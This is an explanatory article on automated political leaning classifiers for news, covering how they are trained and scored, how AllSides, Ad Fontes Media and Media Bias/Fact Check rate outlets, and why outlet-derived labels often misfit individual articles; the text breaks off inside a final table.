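# Automated classification of political leaning in news: label errors, dependence on the outlet, and failure on new outlets, years and countries

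## What does a political leaning classifier do, and how is it tested?

A political leaning classifier is a program that places a news text, or the outlet that published it, on a political scale, usually left, centre or right. It is trained on examples that already have a label. An outlet is any publisher of news, such as a newspaper, a broadcaster or a news site. Most of the research concerns the United States, where left roughly means liberal and Democratic and right means conservative and Republican. People can also classify texts by hand, but *Political Leaning and Politicalness Classification of Texts* (Volf and Simko, 2025) points out that this becomes expensive at the volume in which text now appears.

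News aggregators and researchers use political leaning labels, as do, more recently, auditors of AI systems. Aggregators such as AllSides and Ground News show articles on the same event from differently leaning outlets side by side. *The Media Bias Taxonomy* (Spinde, Hinterreiter and colleagues, 2023) describes these sites as a way for readers to compare coverage. Researchers use the labels to measure what people read. In *Article-Level Slant and Polarization of News Consumption on Social Media*, Braghieri, Eichmeyer and colleagues (2026) scored about a million articles and found that the partisan gap in Facebook news reading was 53% larger than outlet-level scores imply. To audit AI training data, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, ran a classifier on samples of the text used to train open language models. They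 found between 1.7 and 6.3 times as many left-leaning documents as right-leaning ones, depending on the collection.

### From an article to a probability

An early classifier would have counted phrases in a newspaper article about, for example, a bill to abolish the tax on inherited estates. In 2010 the economists Gentzkow and Shapiro scored 433 newspapers by whether they printed phrases used by Republican members of Congress, such as "death tax", or by Democratic members, such as "estate tax". Nakov, Sencar and colleagues (2021) describe this work in *A Survey on Predicting the Factuality and the Bias of News Media*.

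Later classifiers mostly start from a pre-trained language model and build their own features. *Journalist Ideology and the Production of News* (Boxell, Conway and Longuet-Marx, 2026) used RoBERTa, a 2019 refinement of the language model BERT. Pre-training hides words in a very large body of text and adjusts the model until it predicts them well from the words on both sides. The program first cuts the estate-tax article into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. RoBERTa accepts 512 tokens, or roughly 512 words, so it never processes the last third of the article. Each remaining token becomes a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, and successive layers of the model recompute that vector using the surrounding tokens. The result is a single vector that represents the article.

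A final layer turns this vector into one score per class by multiplying each number by a learned weight and adding up. Suppose the scores are 1.2 for left, 0.3 for centre and 2.0 for right. The softmax function, which Jurafsky and Martin (2025) set out in *Speech and Language Processing*, converts a set of scores *z* into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_{left}} + e^{z_{centre}} + e^{z_{right}}}$$

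Here that gives 0.28 for left, 0.11 for centre and 0.61 for right, and the program answers "right".

Training sets the weights. For each training article, the program computes a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the labelled class. The loss for the estate-tax article is 0.49 if its label is "right" and 1.29 if its label is "left". The training procedure then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over the whole collection. It doesn't check whether the labels are correct, so a wrong label shifts the weights towards reproducing the mistake.

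A large generative model can classify articles without this training. The prompts in *The explanation makes sense* (2026) contain definitions of the classes, the article and an instruction to reply with one word. Ceron and colleagues combined two such models and used one of them to break ties.

Every method needs a definition of the class between left and right, and projects define it differently. In the dataset that Baly, Da San Martino and colleagues (2020) built for *We Can Detect Your Bias*, "center" means that an article leans towards a centrist ideology, which excludes articles without politics. In the prompts for *The explanation makes sense*, an article is centre if it is neutral or balances both sides. Ceron and colleagues call the class neutral and include everything without an evident left or right leaning, even text with no politics. "Centre" scores are therefore hard to compare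 across these projects.

The classifier's three probabilities must sum to one, so it assigns a leaning even to non-political text, such as a football report. Volf and Simko tried a separate filter for political content on a collection of news articles labelled for leaning, and it marked about two thirds of the sample as non-political. When they looked at individual cases, most of those articles were indeed non-political.

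### Leaning, stance, hyperpartisanship and reliability

Spinde and colleagues criticize research on media bias for using terms loosely and giving different names to similar things. Political leaning is easily confused with three related concepts.

Stance is the position a text takes for or against a particular person, party or policy. *Structuring the Space of Perspectives* (2026) distinguishes a stance, which needs a target, from an ideology, which is a stable outlook that covers many targets. A socialist columnist who attacks a left-wing government's housing bill takes a stance against the bill, but the column may still lean left. Stance also differs from tone. The survey *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025) gives the example "The policy is harsh but necessary", which is negative in tone but supportive in stance. A stance can be evidence of leaning when the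 positions on an issue are recognised as left or right. Ceron and colleagues, for instance, count a document in favour of a liberal society as left and one against it as right.

Hyperpartisanship is extreme one-sidedness in either direction. *Computational Assessment of Hyperpartisanship in News Titles* (2023) quotes a definition of hyperpartisan articles as ones that look like ordinary news but ignore opposing views or attack them fiercely. A hyperpartisanship detector should put a far-left and a far-right article in the same class, while a leaning classifier should put them at opposite ends of the political spectrum.

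Factual reliability concerns whether the claims are true. Nakov and colleagues note that highly biased outlets are less likely to be factual, and argue for predicting bias and factuality together. This is a correlation across outlets, so a left or right label does not establish whether an article is accurate, and a centrist article can also be wrong.

### Articles and outlets

A classifier can label individual articles or whole outlets. Nakov and colleagues describe two simple ways to label an outlet from its articles. One averages the articles' vectors and classifies the average, and the other classifies each article and averages the probabilities. Averaging makes sense because a left-wing outlet can print a few right-wing articles and still be left-wing.

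Other methods classify an outlet without using its articles. In one experiment in *Profiling News Media for Factuality and Bias Using LLMs* (2025), the language model received only an outlet's domain name and a policy area, such as taxes or immigration, and had to state the outlet's leaning in that area from its training data. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) uses scores based on who shares an outlet on Twitter. The scores run from −1, for outlets shared mainly by registered Democrats, to +1, for those shared mainly by registered Republicans, with cut-offs at −0.33 and 0.33 between left, centre and right.

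An outlet's leaning also depends on which stories its editors choose to run. A newspaper could favour one party through that choice alone, even if every article it printed was even-handed. A program that classifies one article at a time has no access to the stories the editors left out.

### Training sets, test sets and scores

Researchers divide their labelled articles into three parts. The classifier sets its weights using the training set. The researchers use the validation set, also called the development set, to choose between versions of the classifier. Boxell and colleagues trained for 25 passes through the data and kept the weights from the fourth, where the loss on the validation articles was lowest. Researchers hold back the test set until the end, and the score on it is supposed to show how well the classifier will do on articles it has never processed.

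Articles that appear in both the training and test data can spoil a test. Boxell and colleagues removed every validation article whose text also appeared in the training data. Volf and Simko found that two public datasets shared 5,132 articles, 80% of the smaller one, so a model trained on one and tested on the other would be tested on many of its training articles.

The simplest score is accuracy, the share of test articles that get the right label. An invented test set of 100 articles shows why it needs company:

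| | Classifier: left | Classifier: centre | Classifier: right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label: left | 40 | 2 | 8 | 50 |
| Label: centre | 8 | 5 | 7 | 20 |
| Label: right | 2 | 3 | 25 | 30 |

The correct answers lie on the diagonal and total 40 + 5 + 25 = 70 out of 100 articles, an accuracy of 70%. But the classifier found only 5 of the 20 centre articles. Precision is the share of articles assigned to a class that belong to it, and recall is the share of articles belonging to a class that the classifier found. For centre, precision is 5 out of 10, or 0.50, and recall is 5 out of 20, or 0.25. The F1 score combines them as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which stays close to the lower of the two. It is 0.80 for left, 0.33 for centre and 0.71 for right. Macro-F1 is the plain average of these three scores, 0.62, so each class counts equally, however few articles it has.

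A classifier's score should also be compared with a baseline. The majority-class baseline is the score from giving every article the most common label. In the invented set that label is "left", which gives an accuracy of 50% but a macro-F1 of only 0.22, because centre and right each have an F1 of zero. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time with three equally likely labels and 50% with two, so Volf and Simko warn against comparing classifiers that have a centre class with those that do not.

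Even macro-F1 can hide uneven errors across classes. Ceron and colleagues tested their classifier on 2,923 news articles with article-level labels, assigned by people who had read the individual article, and reached a macro-F1 of 0.73. Recall was 0.75 for right-leaning articles but 0.59 for left-leaning ones. These separate figures are more useful than the average for anyone using such a classifier to count left and right documents.

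### Two ways to divide the articles

The choice of test articles can matter more than the choice of score. A random split assigns each article to the training or test set by chance, so articles from one outlet can appear in both. An outlet-held-out split keeps all of an outlet's articles in the same set, so the classifier is tested only on outlets that were not in its training data.

Baly and colleagues built both from 34,737 articles by 73 outlets, in such a way that the test articles were identical. They took 100 articles from each of 12 outlets as the test set. For the outlet-held-out split they threw away the other 5,470 articles from those 12 outlets, and for the random split they put them back into the pool for training and validation. The model was BERT, by now an old one:

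| | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, random split | 79.83% | 80.19 |
| BERT, outlet-held-out split | 36.75% | 35.53 |
| Majority-class baseline | 41.67% | 19.61 |

On the same 1,200 articles, accuracy fell by 43 points when the model had no training articles from the test outlets. Its accuracy was then below the baseline's, though its macro-F1 was still higher. The random split also had almost 4,000 more training articles, but that is unlikely to explain so large a drop. A more serious limitation is that Baly and colleagues trained each model only once and tested on only 12 outlets, and a different 12 might have given a somewhat different figure.

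Boxell and colleagues found a smaller gap when they made the same kind of comparison in 2026, averaging over five different divisions of the data. Balanced accuracy, the average of the recall for each class, was 83.1% when articles from one outlet could appear on both sides of the split and 76.9% when they could not, a difference that was not statistically significant. Their classifier has two classes instead of three, so these figures are not exactly comparable with those for BERT. They also labelled each article differently, by the party of the politician who had shared it on Twitter. Two articles from the same newspaper can therefore have opposite labels, so identifying the newspaper is not enough to determine the label.

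### Labels that belong to the outlet

In most datasets of news articles, each article gets the label of the outlet that published it, and that label usually comes from an organisation that rates outlets. This method is called distant supervision. Five of the seven news datasets that Volf and Simko collected got their labels this way.

Distant supervision is attractive mostly because labelling articles one by one takes time and political expertise. Readers can also disagree about the labels. Braghieri and colleagues hired two expert raters, who labelled 3,759 articles with a research assistant. With distant supervision, a program can use one list of rated outlets to label every article it can download. A 2019 competition on hyperpartisan news offered 754,000 articles labelled by distant supervision and 1,273 labelled by hand, but according to Baly and colleagues, the best systems all got their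 top results by training on the hand-labelled articles alone.

Training with distant supervision depends on the outlet's label being right often enough for the classifier to learn a useful pattern. Using outlet labels for testing is riskier, because they determine which answers count as correct. If an outlet rated "right" published 80 right-leaning articles and 20 centrist ones, a classifier that judged every article correctly would score 80% against the outlet's label. A program that only identified the outlet and looked up its rating would score 100%, and under a random split it would have plenty of that outlet's articles to learn from. A high score against outlet labels therefore doesn't by itself show that a classifier can judge the leaning of individual articles.

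## Where do the political labels come from?

Three American organisations, AllSides, Ad Fontes Media and Media Bias/Fact Check, publish the best-known lists of outlet ratings. All three call what they rate "bias" and place each outlet between left and right. Researchers have also placed outlets by the politics of the people who share them, by paying members of the public to rate articles, and by using the party membership of politicians. These methods can put the same newspaper on different sides of the centre. Some depend on readers' impressions of a text, and others on its content, its audience or party membership.

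### AllSides

AllSides' *Media Bias* list has over 2,400 entries. Outlets and individual writers are rated Left, Lean Left, Center, Lean Right or Right. Outlets also get a number from −6 to +6, where Center covers −0.99 to +0.99, Left begins at −3 and Right begins at +3. AllSides intends the rating to reflect the average judgement of Americans, and writes in its editorial philosophy that "there is no 'accurate' measure of media bias."

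One of AllSides' main methods is a blind survey of the public. *Rating the Bias of Straight Arrow News, The Free Press, The Bulwark* (2026) describes a May 2026 survey of 643 people, 350 recruited by emailing AllSides' own audience and 293 through the polling company SurveyMonkey. For each outlet, the staff collected ten items from two days' top headlines and coverage of two major news events, and removed everything that could identify the outlet. Participants reported their own political leaning, then rated the outlet as a whole, not each item.

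*February 2023 Blind Bias Survey Results* (Mastrine, Weinzierl and Gable, 2023) describes an earlier round in more detail. Participants first read articles from three "anchor" outlets that AllSides considered clear examples of Left, Center and Right. They then read the headlines and first 100 to 150 words of two articles per outlet and rated bias on an 11-point scale. The anchors give participants a common understanding of the scale, but one based on AllSides' existing ratings.

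AllSides averages the answers within each of the five political groups and then averages the five results, so each group counts equally. In the 2023 survey there were 320 participants in the centre group and only 101 on the right. The business channel CNBC got these group averages, in order from the Left group to the Right group, on a reporting scale of −9 to +9:

$$\frac{-0.07 - 0.99 - 1.10 - 2.00 - 2.59}{5} = -1.35$$

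The result is Lean Left, although the two left-leaning groups both placed CNBC in the centre.

An average near zero can also come from disagreement. In May 2026 the libertarian magazine *Reason* scored −0.02, almost exactly in the centre, although about 40% of participants had placed it on the left and another 40% on the right. Scores can also change considerably between surveys. *The Bulwark*, a site founded by conservative critics of Donald Trump, scored −1.60 in the same survey, but about two months earlier it had scored −6.57 on the same scale in AllSides' *Rating the Bias of Bloomberg, The Bulwark, Telegraph, Reuters, Christian Broadcasting Network* (2026). The two surveys used different articles and different groups of participants, and the earlier one had only 22 people in its Right group, whose ratings made up a fifth of the average. The five-point difference is more likely to come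 from sampling than from a change in the site's politics.

The other main method is an editorial review. AllSides assembles six to nine trained reviewers, with equal numbers from the left, centre and right. They look at the outlet's homepage, headlines, articles and photographs, going back as far as six months, and each reaches a private judgement. After a discussion, in which they may change their minds, each reviewer gives a number between −6 and +6. AllSides averages the numbers within each political group and then across the groups. The panel can replace the result with another number if everyone present agrees. AllSides doesn't use a scoring rubric because it thinks fixed weights would introduce a bias of their own. It gives the example of a sensational headline beside a neutral photograph. Averaging the two would produce a rating of moderate bias, while most readers would notice only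 the headline.

In February 2026, AllSides (2026) introduced a version of the review without the discussion. Six reviewers separately score 15 headlines and seven full articles in their original format, and the articles count for more in the average. *The Bulwark* was the first outlet reviewed this way, and its rating moved from Lean Right to Left, at −3.57. All three articles AllSides cites as examples of left-leaning content criticise Trump or his administration, so the new rating may partly reflect the site's stance on one politician rather than a general left-wing outlook.

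The final rating is usually an average of survey and editorial results, with recent ones counting for more. A review keeps its full weight for seven months, AllSides explains, and has 55% of it after 15 months and 10% after two years. The staff can adjust the outcome. AllSides says its methods usually agree, but the published 2023 surveys include several cases where they did not:

| Outlet | Blind survey | Earlier rating | Rating after the survey |
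|---|---|---|---|
| One America News | 2.06, Lean Right | Right | Right |
| Fox News | 3.01, Right | Right | Right |
| CNN | −0.67, Center | Left | Lean Left |
| CNBC | −1.35, Lean Left | Center | Center |
| Axios | −2.35, Lean Left | Center | Lean Left |
| *Wall Street Journal* | −2.76, Lean Left | Center | Center |

In four of the six cases, the final category differs from the one the public chose. For CNBC, the judgment of three reviewers counted for more than a survey of 779 people.

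Visitors to the AllSides website can also vote on whether they agree with a rating. AllSides does not count these votes towards the rating, because voters know which outlet they are judging and are not a balanced sample, but many disagreements can trigger a new review. Some ratings rest only on an "independent review" by a single member of staff, which AllSides calls its lowest level of analysis, so it publishes a confidence level with each rating. Some studies ignore this level, such as *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021), which therefore treats a single reviewer's impression the same as a rating based on several surveys.

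### Ad Fontes Media

Ad Fontes Media builds its outlet ratings from scores for single articles. *Content Analysis Methodology Paper* (Otero, Heldebrandt and colleagues, updated July 2026) describes a team of 40 active analysts. At least three of them score each article, including one who identifies as left-leaning, one as centrist and one as right-leaning. The company checks these identities by giving analysts a questionnaire on 23 subjects and asking them to place one another politically.

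The analysts meet by video call. Each reads the article alone and scores it from −42 (far left) to +42 (far right). They consider the political positions it advocates, the language it uses about issues and opponents, and what it leaves out compared with other coverage. A facilitator then displays all the scores. If the scores are within eight points of each other, the article's score is their average, so −4, −6 and −11 would give −7. If they are further apart, say −2, −6 and −14, the analysts explain their reasoning and may change their scores. If they still disagree, the article goes to a second panel.

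This procedure catches careless readings, but it also produces some of the agreement in the finished data, because scores that analysts change after hearing their colleagues are not independent judgements. Otero and colleagues put the standard deviation between analysts, a measure of how far their scores spread around the average, at about three points, which is small on an 84-point scale.

Ad Fontes Media bases its political scale on the positions of American politicians. Its *Rating Political Position* instructs analysts to place the line between "strong" and "hyper-partisan" at the positions of each party's mainstream leaders. The most extreme category is for positions beyond those of any elected official. The same opinion can therefore get a different rating if the parties' positions change. Since March 2025 the company has judged foreign outlets against the politics of their own countries.

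Ad Fontes requires at least 15 scored articles to give an outlet a full rating. Staff choose articles by prominence, such as their place on the page, because outlets often promote their most opinionated work. The outlet's score is a weighted average in which articles count for more the further they are from zero. If ten articles score 0 and five score +18, the plain average is +6. Ad Fontes' score would be further to the right, but outsiders cannot calculate how far because the formula is secret. Otero and colleagues say that *The New York Times* skews left and *The Wall Street Journal* skews right largely because of their opinion sections. A dataset that applied those ratings to the two papers' news reports would label the reports partly by the opinion sections.

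A score near zero is ambiguous, because the article may be centrist, balance opposing views, stick to facts, or have nothing to do with politics.

### Media Bias/Fact Check

At Media Bias/Fact Check, one editor has the final say, and there is no averaging over people with different politics. Media Bias/Fact Check's *Methodology*, updated in August 2026, sets a minimum of ten headlines and five full news stories per outlet. Researchers, contractors and volunteers may collect the evidence. The outlet then gets four scores from −10 to +10: for the economic system it promotes (*E*), its social values (*S*), the balance of its straight news reporting (*N*), and its opinion pieces and loaded language (*O*). The overall score is a weighted sum:

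$$\text{bias} = 0.35E + 0.35S + 0.15N + 0.15O$$

In the organisation's own example, an outlet scores −2.5 on economics, −7.5 on social values, −5 on news and 0 on opinion. Its overall score is −4.25, which falls in the "Left-Center" band (−2.0 to −4.9). Outlets scoring from −1.9 to +1.9 are labelled "Least Biased".

News reporting makes up only 15% of an outlet's total score from Media Bias/Fact Check. An outlet with perfectly balanced news stories and a score of −5 in each of the other three categories would still get −4.25. This weighting is reasonable for describing what an outlet stands for, but less suitable for labelling its news stories, which in this example are all balanced. The decimal places also make the scores look more precise than they are, since they come from the weights and not from a large number of raters. Media Bias/Fact Check calls the ratings structured editorial assessments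 and asks researchers to use them only for whole outlets. The current method applies to outlets reviewed since January 2025, so the database can contain scores from two methods.

*Stop using Media Bias/Fact Check in research* (2026) also criticises the organisation for explaining its scale with seven categories but distributing its data with five, and for publishing a credibility score that already includes bias. For example, a young outlet with a "High" rating for factual reporting (three points) and medium traffic (one point) gets three more points if it is rated Least Biased, but only one more if it is rated Left or Right. The first total, seven, means high credibility, and the second, five, means medium credibility. If a researcher used these scores to show that partisan outlets are less credible, the result would partly come from the formula, which gives those outlets fewer points.

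### Scores based on the audience

Researchers can also score an outlet by who shares its links, without reading its articles. *DomainDemo* (2025) is a dataset of which groups of Twitter users shared links to which websites between May 2011 and April 2022. It divides the users by party, age, gender, race and state, and provides the pattern across all websites as a baseline. The baseline matters because Twitter's users are not representative of the country. If Democrats did 60% of all sharing, an outlet that got 60% of its shares from Democrats would have a typical audience for Twitter.

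Audience-based scores can cover very many outlets, including small ones that no panel would rate, and they require no judgement about content. However, they assume that people choose outlets close to their own views. Budak, Goel and Rao (2016) point out in *Fair and Balanced?* that this gives an outlet's relative position at best. If two newspapers differ only slightly and every reader picks the one a little closer to their own views, one newspaper could have an entirely Democratic audience and the other an entirely Republican one. Their scores would then be at opposite ends of the scale even though their articles were nearly the same.

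People also share articles for reasons other than agreement. Some share an article to attack it, and most people who share articles from a Democratic city's local paper will be Democrats, whatever the paper prints.

### Crowdsourced ratings of articles

To measure content directly, Budak and colleagues began with 803,146 articles that 13 large American news outlets and two political blogs published in 2013. They trained one classifier to identify news articles and another to identify those about American politics, which left about 115,000 articles, or 14%. They then randomly sampled 10,502 of these, taking at most two per outlet per day, with widely read articles more likely to be chosen.

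The researchers recruited 749 judges through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The judges lived in the United States and had passed a test of political knowledge. Two of them judged each article, one with the outlet's name and one without it. They rated on separate five-point scales how positive or negative the article was towards Democrats and towards Republicans, rather than placing it on a single scale from left to right. The researchers converted each answer to a number from −1 to +1, where numbers above zero favour the Republican side, and averaged the two. An article that was somewhat negative towards Democrats (0.5) and neutral towards Republicans (0) would score 0.25.

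The order of the outlets was the expected one, from the blog Daily Kos on the left to Breitbart on the right, but the distances were small. *The New York Times* averaged −0.05 and Fox News +0.11. That difference of 0.16 is about a third of one step on the five-point scale. Even the two blogs were only at −0.24 and +0.17. There were three main reasons:

- Most political news was neutral. In *The New York Times*, about 70% of descriptive news articles were neutral, 20% leaned left and 10% leaned right.
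- Outlets differed mainly in how harshly they treated the side they disliked. Nearly all of them were on average negative about both parties.
- Opinion was much more partisan than reporting. On Fox News, opinion pieces averaged 0.28 and descriptive news 0.03.

The researchers also checked whether the outlets differed in the subjects they covered, and found a clear pattern only for scandals. Scandals involving Democrats made up 4% of political articles in *The New York Times* and almost 10% on Fox News.

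These results are good evidence that an outlet's reputation can be far more partisan than its typical news article. However, the study's two questions cover only how articles treat the two parties, which can understate ideological differences. An article that is very negative about both parties scores zero, just like a dry report of a vote. An essay in favour of gun rights that mentioned neither party would also score zero if the judges answered the questions literally. The articles also date from before Trump's presidency, so the sizes of the gaps may differ today.

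### Labels from a politician's party

Party membership is a matter of record, so a researcher can label every speech in Congress by the speaker's party without asking anyone to judge the text. Gentzkow and Shapiro drew their list of partisan phrases from speeches labelled this way. Earlier, Groseclose and Milyo (2005), whose work Budak and colleagues also describe, counted how often news outlets cited various policy groups and compared the counts with those for members of Congress whose ideology was known. Boxell and colleagues labelled an article by the party of the politician who had shared it.

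A label based on a politician's party describes the person, and the text may have little to do with that party. A Republican senator's speech congratulating a basketball team is labeled Republican. A politician may also share an article to complain about it. Applying a measure based on politicians to news also requires some link between politicians and journalists, and that link can be weak. Budak and colleagues note that most articles contain no strongly partisan phrases and cite no policy groups, so the articles that do may be unrepresentative. Groseclose and Milyo concluded from citations that the American media had a strong liberal bias, while the judges in Budak and colleagues' crowdsourced study found the reporting largely neutral.

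### One newspaper, several leanings

*The Wall Street Journal* shows how much the choice of method can matter:

| Method | What it uses | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Budak and colleagues | How its 2013 articles treat the two parties | Relatively conservative |
| Earlier automated studies | Its audience, or the groups it cites | Left-leaning |
| AllSides blind survey, 2023 | How unbranded news strikes the public | Lean Left |
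| AllSides rating of its news | Survey and editorial review together | Center |
| Ad Fontes Media | Prominent news and opinion, with extreme articles counting for more | Skews right |

Budak and colleagues note that their result conflicts with the earlier studies. The survey figure comes from AllSides, which kept its Center rating after an editorial review. The results could all be correct, since they cover different periods and different material. Ad Fontes includes the opinion section, while AllSides rates the newspaper's news separately. But depending on the list, a classifier could receive the same article labelled "left", "centre" or "right", and it would learn to predict something different in each case.

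### Do the rating lists agree?

Published comparisons of outlet ratings often find high agreement. *Structuring Quantitative Image Analysis with Object Prominence* (2024) checked its own hand-coded outlet scores, based on 15 articles per outlet, against two published ratings. One annotator's average scores had a correlation of 0.92 with Media Bias/Fact Check over seven outlets and 0.93 with Ad Fontes over eight. A correlation of 1 would mean that the scores rise and fall together perfectly.

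This is a comparison of each list with a third set of ratings, but it also limits how far the two lists can be from each other. If two variables have correlations *a* and *b* with a third, the correlation *r* between them must satisfy

$$r \ge ab - \sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}$$

With 0.92 and 0.93, this gives at least 0.71. The calculation is approximate, because one comparison included an outlet that the other did not. There are also only seven outlets, so the usual 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.92 runs from about 0.54 to 0.99.

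Two lists can be highly correlated and still put the same outlet in different categories. AllSides begins Lean Left one sixth of the way from the middle of its scale to the left end, and Media Bias/Fact Check begins Left-Center one fifth of the way. An outlet 18% of the way to the left end on both scales would be Lean Left on AllSides and Least Biased on Media Bias/Fact Check. Correlations are also higher when a sample contains outlets from both extremes. Almost everyone will place Breitbart to the right of Daily Kos, and agreement on these easy cases can hide disagreement about the outlets in between, where a classifier's labels are most doubtful.

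Even perfect agreement would not show that the ratings are valid, meaning that they measure what the researcher wants to know. People who rate outlets can share the same mistake. For example, they may find an article more conservative because they know it is from Fox News. Budak and colleagues tested this and found that judges answered two questions about parties similarly whether or not they saw the outlet's name. Errors from sampling similar articles are harder to rule out. AllSides and Ad Fontes both favour prominent content, so they could agree about an outlet's front page and both be wrong about the rest of what it publishes.

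Agreement can also be high because one answer is very common. In the crowdsourced study, two judges, only one of whom saw the outlet's name, agreed 81% of the time. If two people assigned labels at random in the proportions of *The New York Times* (70% neutral, 20% left and 10% right), they would still agree on 54% of articles. But Budak and colleagues found that reliability remained comparable with earlier studies when they left out the neutral articles, so chance does not fully explain the agreement. Even so, reliable judgments of how an article treats Democrats may not be valid measures of whether it leans left.

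### Does AllSides rate single articles?

AllSides generally labels articles on its website Left, Center or Right according to the rating of the outlet or writer, rather than rating each article separately. It says in its *News Curation Principles* that it rates "the perspective of sources" and uses those ratings to balance its news feed. According to AllSides, a third of the articles each day come from outlets in the two left categories, a third from Center outlets and a third from outlets in the two right categories. When AllSides examined Bing News, it also counted articles by the rating of the outlet that published them.

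There are two partial exceptions. In the new form of editorial review, reviewers now score single articles, but they use the scores to calculate the outlet's rating. AllSides also offers a Bias Checker, which estimates the leaning of any article a user submits, but this tool is separate from the published ratings. AllSides built it on the language model ChatGPT-4o and adjusted it to match its human reviewers.

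By July 2026, Ad Fontes had 94,600 human ratings of individual articles and episodes. It uses them to train a program that scores about 150,000 articles a day from outlets it has already rated, with an average error of about four points. Researchers who take only an outlet's overall score from Ad Fontes lose this article-level detail. With AllSides, a "Center" label on an article normally means that the article came from a Center outlet, and AllSides warns in *A "Center" Media Bias Rating Doesn't Mean Neutral* (2019) that such an outlet may run individual articles that show bias.

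## How often is an outlet's label wrong for a single article?

People who read the articles themselves have disagreed with the outlet's label far more often than the published rate of 3.11%, and for some large outlets in at least half of all cases. The 3.11% comes from Baly and colleagues, who found that 1,080 of the 34,737 articles in their dataset had a different label from their outlet's. Volf and Simko cite it as the error rate of labels taken from outlets and consider it acceptable. The figure is probably so low because it mostly compares AllSides' ratings with one another, not with the content of the articles.

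### What the 3.11% measures

Baly and colleagues downloaded the articles and labels from AllSides and describe the labels as annotations of individual articles. They attribute the labels to blind surveys, editorial reviews, third-party analysis, independent reviews and community feedback, which are the methods AllSides uses to rate outlets. Chun, Choi and Kwon (2025) reused the dataset in *Political Bias Prediction Models Focus on Source Cues, Not Semantics* and report that each article has the AllSides rating of its outlet. Jararweh and Mueen (2024), in *POLOR*, also include it among the datasets whose labels are copied from the outlet, and give the example that AllSides marks every *New York Times* article as liberal. AllSides says that it uses outlet ratings to balance its news feed, which supports the two later papers.

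Baly and colleagues do not explain why 1,080 articles have different labels from their outlets. The labels cannot all have been copied from a single rating per outlet, because then every article would match its outlet. AllSides rates some writers separately, so an article by a conservative columnist in a left-rated newspaper could have the columnist's rating. AllSides also revises its ratings, so articles from before and after a revision could have different labels. Either practice would produce some mismatches without anyone judging the article itself.

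A program that identified each article's outlet and looked up that outlet's label would match the dataset's label for 96.89% of the articles. This figure measures how closely the dataset's labels follow the outlet. Finding how often an outlet's label is wrong would require a separate judgement of each text. Even then, the result might not hold for news in general, because the articles are not a random sample. AllSides' editors picked them to show coverage of the same events from the left, centre and right, so they may have preferred articles that were typical of their outlet's side.

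### Estimates from people who read the articles

Ganguly, Kulshrestha and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical Evaluation of Three Common Assumptions in Building Political Media Bias Datasets*, collected article-level labels from human annotators to test three assumptions that dataset builders often make: that annotators' own politics do not affect their labels, that articles follow the leaning of their outlet, and that an outlet has the same leaning on every topic. They warn that these assumptions "could be invalid even for a small dataset."

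Going by the crowdsourced ratings that Budak and colleagues collected for 2013, the label "left" would be wrong for about 80% of the descriptive political articles in *The New York Times* and "centre" for about 30%, since most of the articles were neutral. Among opinion pieces on Fox News, 63% leaned right, 6% leaned left and 31% were neutral, so "right" would be wrong for 37%. These figures probably overstate the share of neutral articles, because the judges rated only how an article treated the two parties.

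Braghieri and colleagues avoided that limitation by asking experts to place each article between left and right, based on its language, its position on the issue and whether it dwelt on subjects that matter most to one party's supporters. A language model trained on these ratings then scored the rest of the articles, all from 2019. At both *The New York Times* and Fox News, at least half of the articles were neutral or leaned against the outlet's average. Labeling every *Times* article "left" and every Fox article "right" would therefore be wrong at least half the time. The model also makes mistakes, but its scores differed from the experts' by only 0.41 points on average, on a scale spanning five points.

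The error rate depends on what an outlet publishes, and would probably be lower than half for a site that mostly publishes commentary. Both outlets publish a lot of straight reporting, and in this study only 2% of articles other than opinion pieces were strongly slanted (2 or more points from the centre), compared with 43% of opinion pieces.

Braghieri and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation in slant lies between outlets and how much lies within them. Raters' mistakes complicate this, because they make articles from the same outlet look more different than they are. The researchers therefore used two independent ratings of each article. If each rating is the article's true slant *s* plus an unrelated error, then the covariance of the ratings, a measure of how far they rise and fall together, equals the variance of the true slant:

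$$\text{Cov}(s + e_1,\ s + e_2) = \text{Var}(s)$$

With the errors removed in this way, differences between outlets accounted for 30% of the variance and differences within outlets for 70%. An outlet's average is therefore a poor guide to how slanted a particular article is. But the 70% is not an error rate either. If an outlet published both mildly and strongly right-leaning articles, its slant would vary a great deal, and the label "right" would still be correct for all of them.

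The errors also depend on the topic. Budak and colleagues compared Fox News with *The New York Times* on 14 topics, and Fox News was further right on all of them. But at both outlets, stories about Republican scandals leaned furthest left and stories about Democratic scandals leaned furthest right. A Fox News report on a Republican senator's corruption trial may well reflect badly on Republicans, but distant supervision would still label it right-leaning.

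### Articles without politics

Many articles have no political leaning at all, and distant supervision gives them one anyway. Budak and colleagues measured how many of each outlet's news stories concerned American politics, after removing sport, entertainment and other soft news:

| Outlet | Share of news stories about American politics |
|---|---|
| BBC News | 6% |
| CNN | 29% |
| *The New York Times* | 36% |
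| Fox News | 46% |
| *The Washington Post* | 58% |
| Daily Kos | 70% |
| Breitbart | 74% |

More than half of Fox News's news stories contained no American politics, but a researcher who applied the outlet's label to every story would mark them all "right". Whether "centre" would be a better label for the non-political stories depends on how the project defines that class. Under Baly and colleagues' definition, a report on an earthquake has no correct label. The two partisan blogs, Daily Kos and Breitbart, published mostly political stories, so their labels would apply to fewer non-political articles than those of a general news organisation.

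Researchers can filter out non-political articles, but not completely. Braghieri and colleagues trained a separate classifier to find coverage of politics and public affairs, and it kept about 1.05 million of 3.27 million articles. In tests, it recognised 90% of the relevant articles and rejected 97% of the others. Volf and Simko considered dropping a collection in which their filter had marked most articles as non-political, but kept it because it was large and included articles labelled as centre.

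### Why more data does not remove the errors

Label noise is the difference between a dataset's labels and the correct ones. A classifier can learn well from noisy labels if the errors are random. Outlet labels are harder to learn from because every article from an outlet gets the same label, so the errors repeat.

Take 100 articles from an outlet rated "right", of which 70 lean right and 30 are neutral. One program only recognises the outlet and always answers "right". A perfect reader judges every article correctly. Their scores depend entirely on the labels in the test:

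| | Accuracy against outlet labels | Accuracy against correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Program that only recognises the outlet | 100% | 70% |
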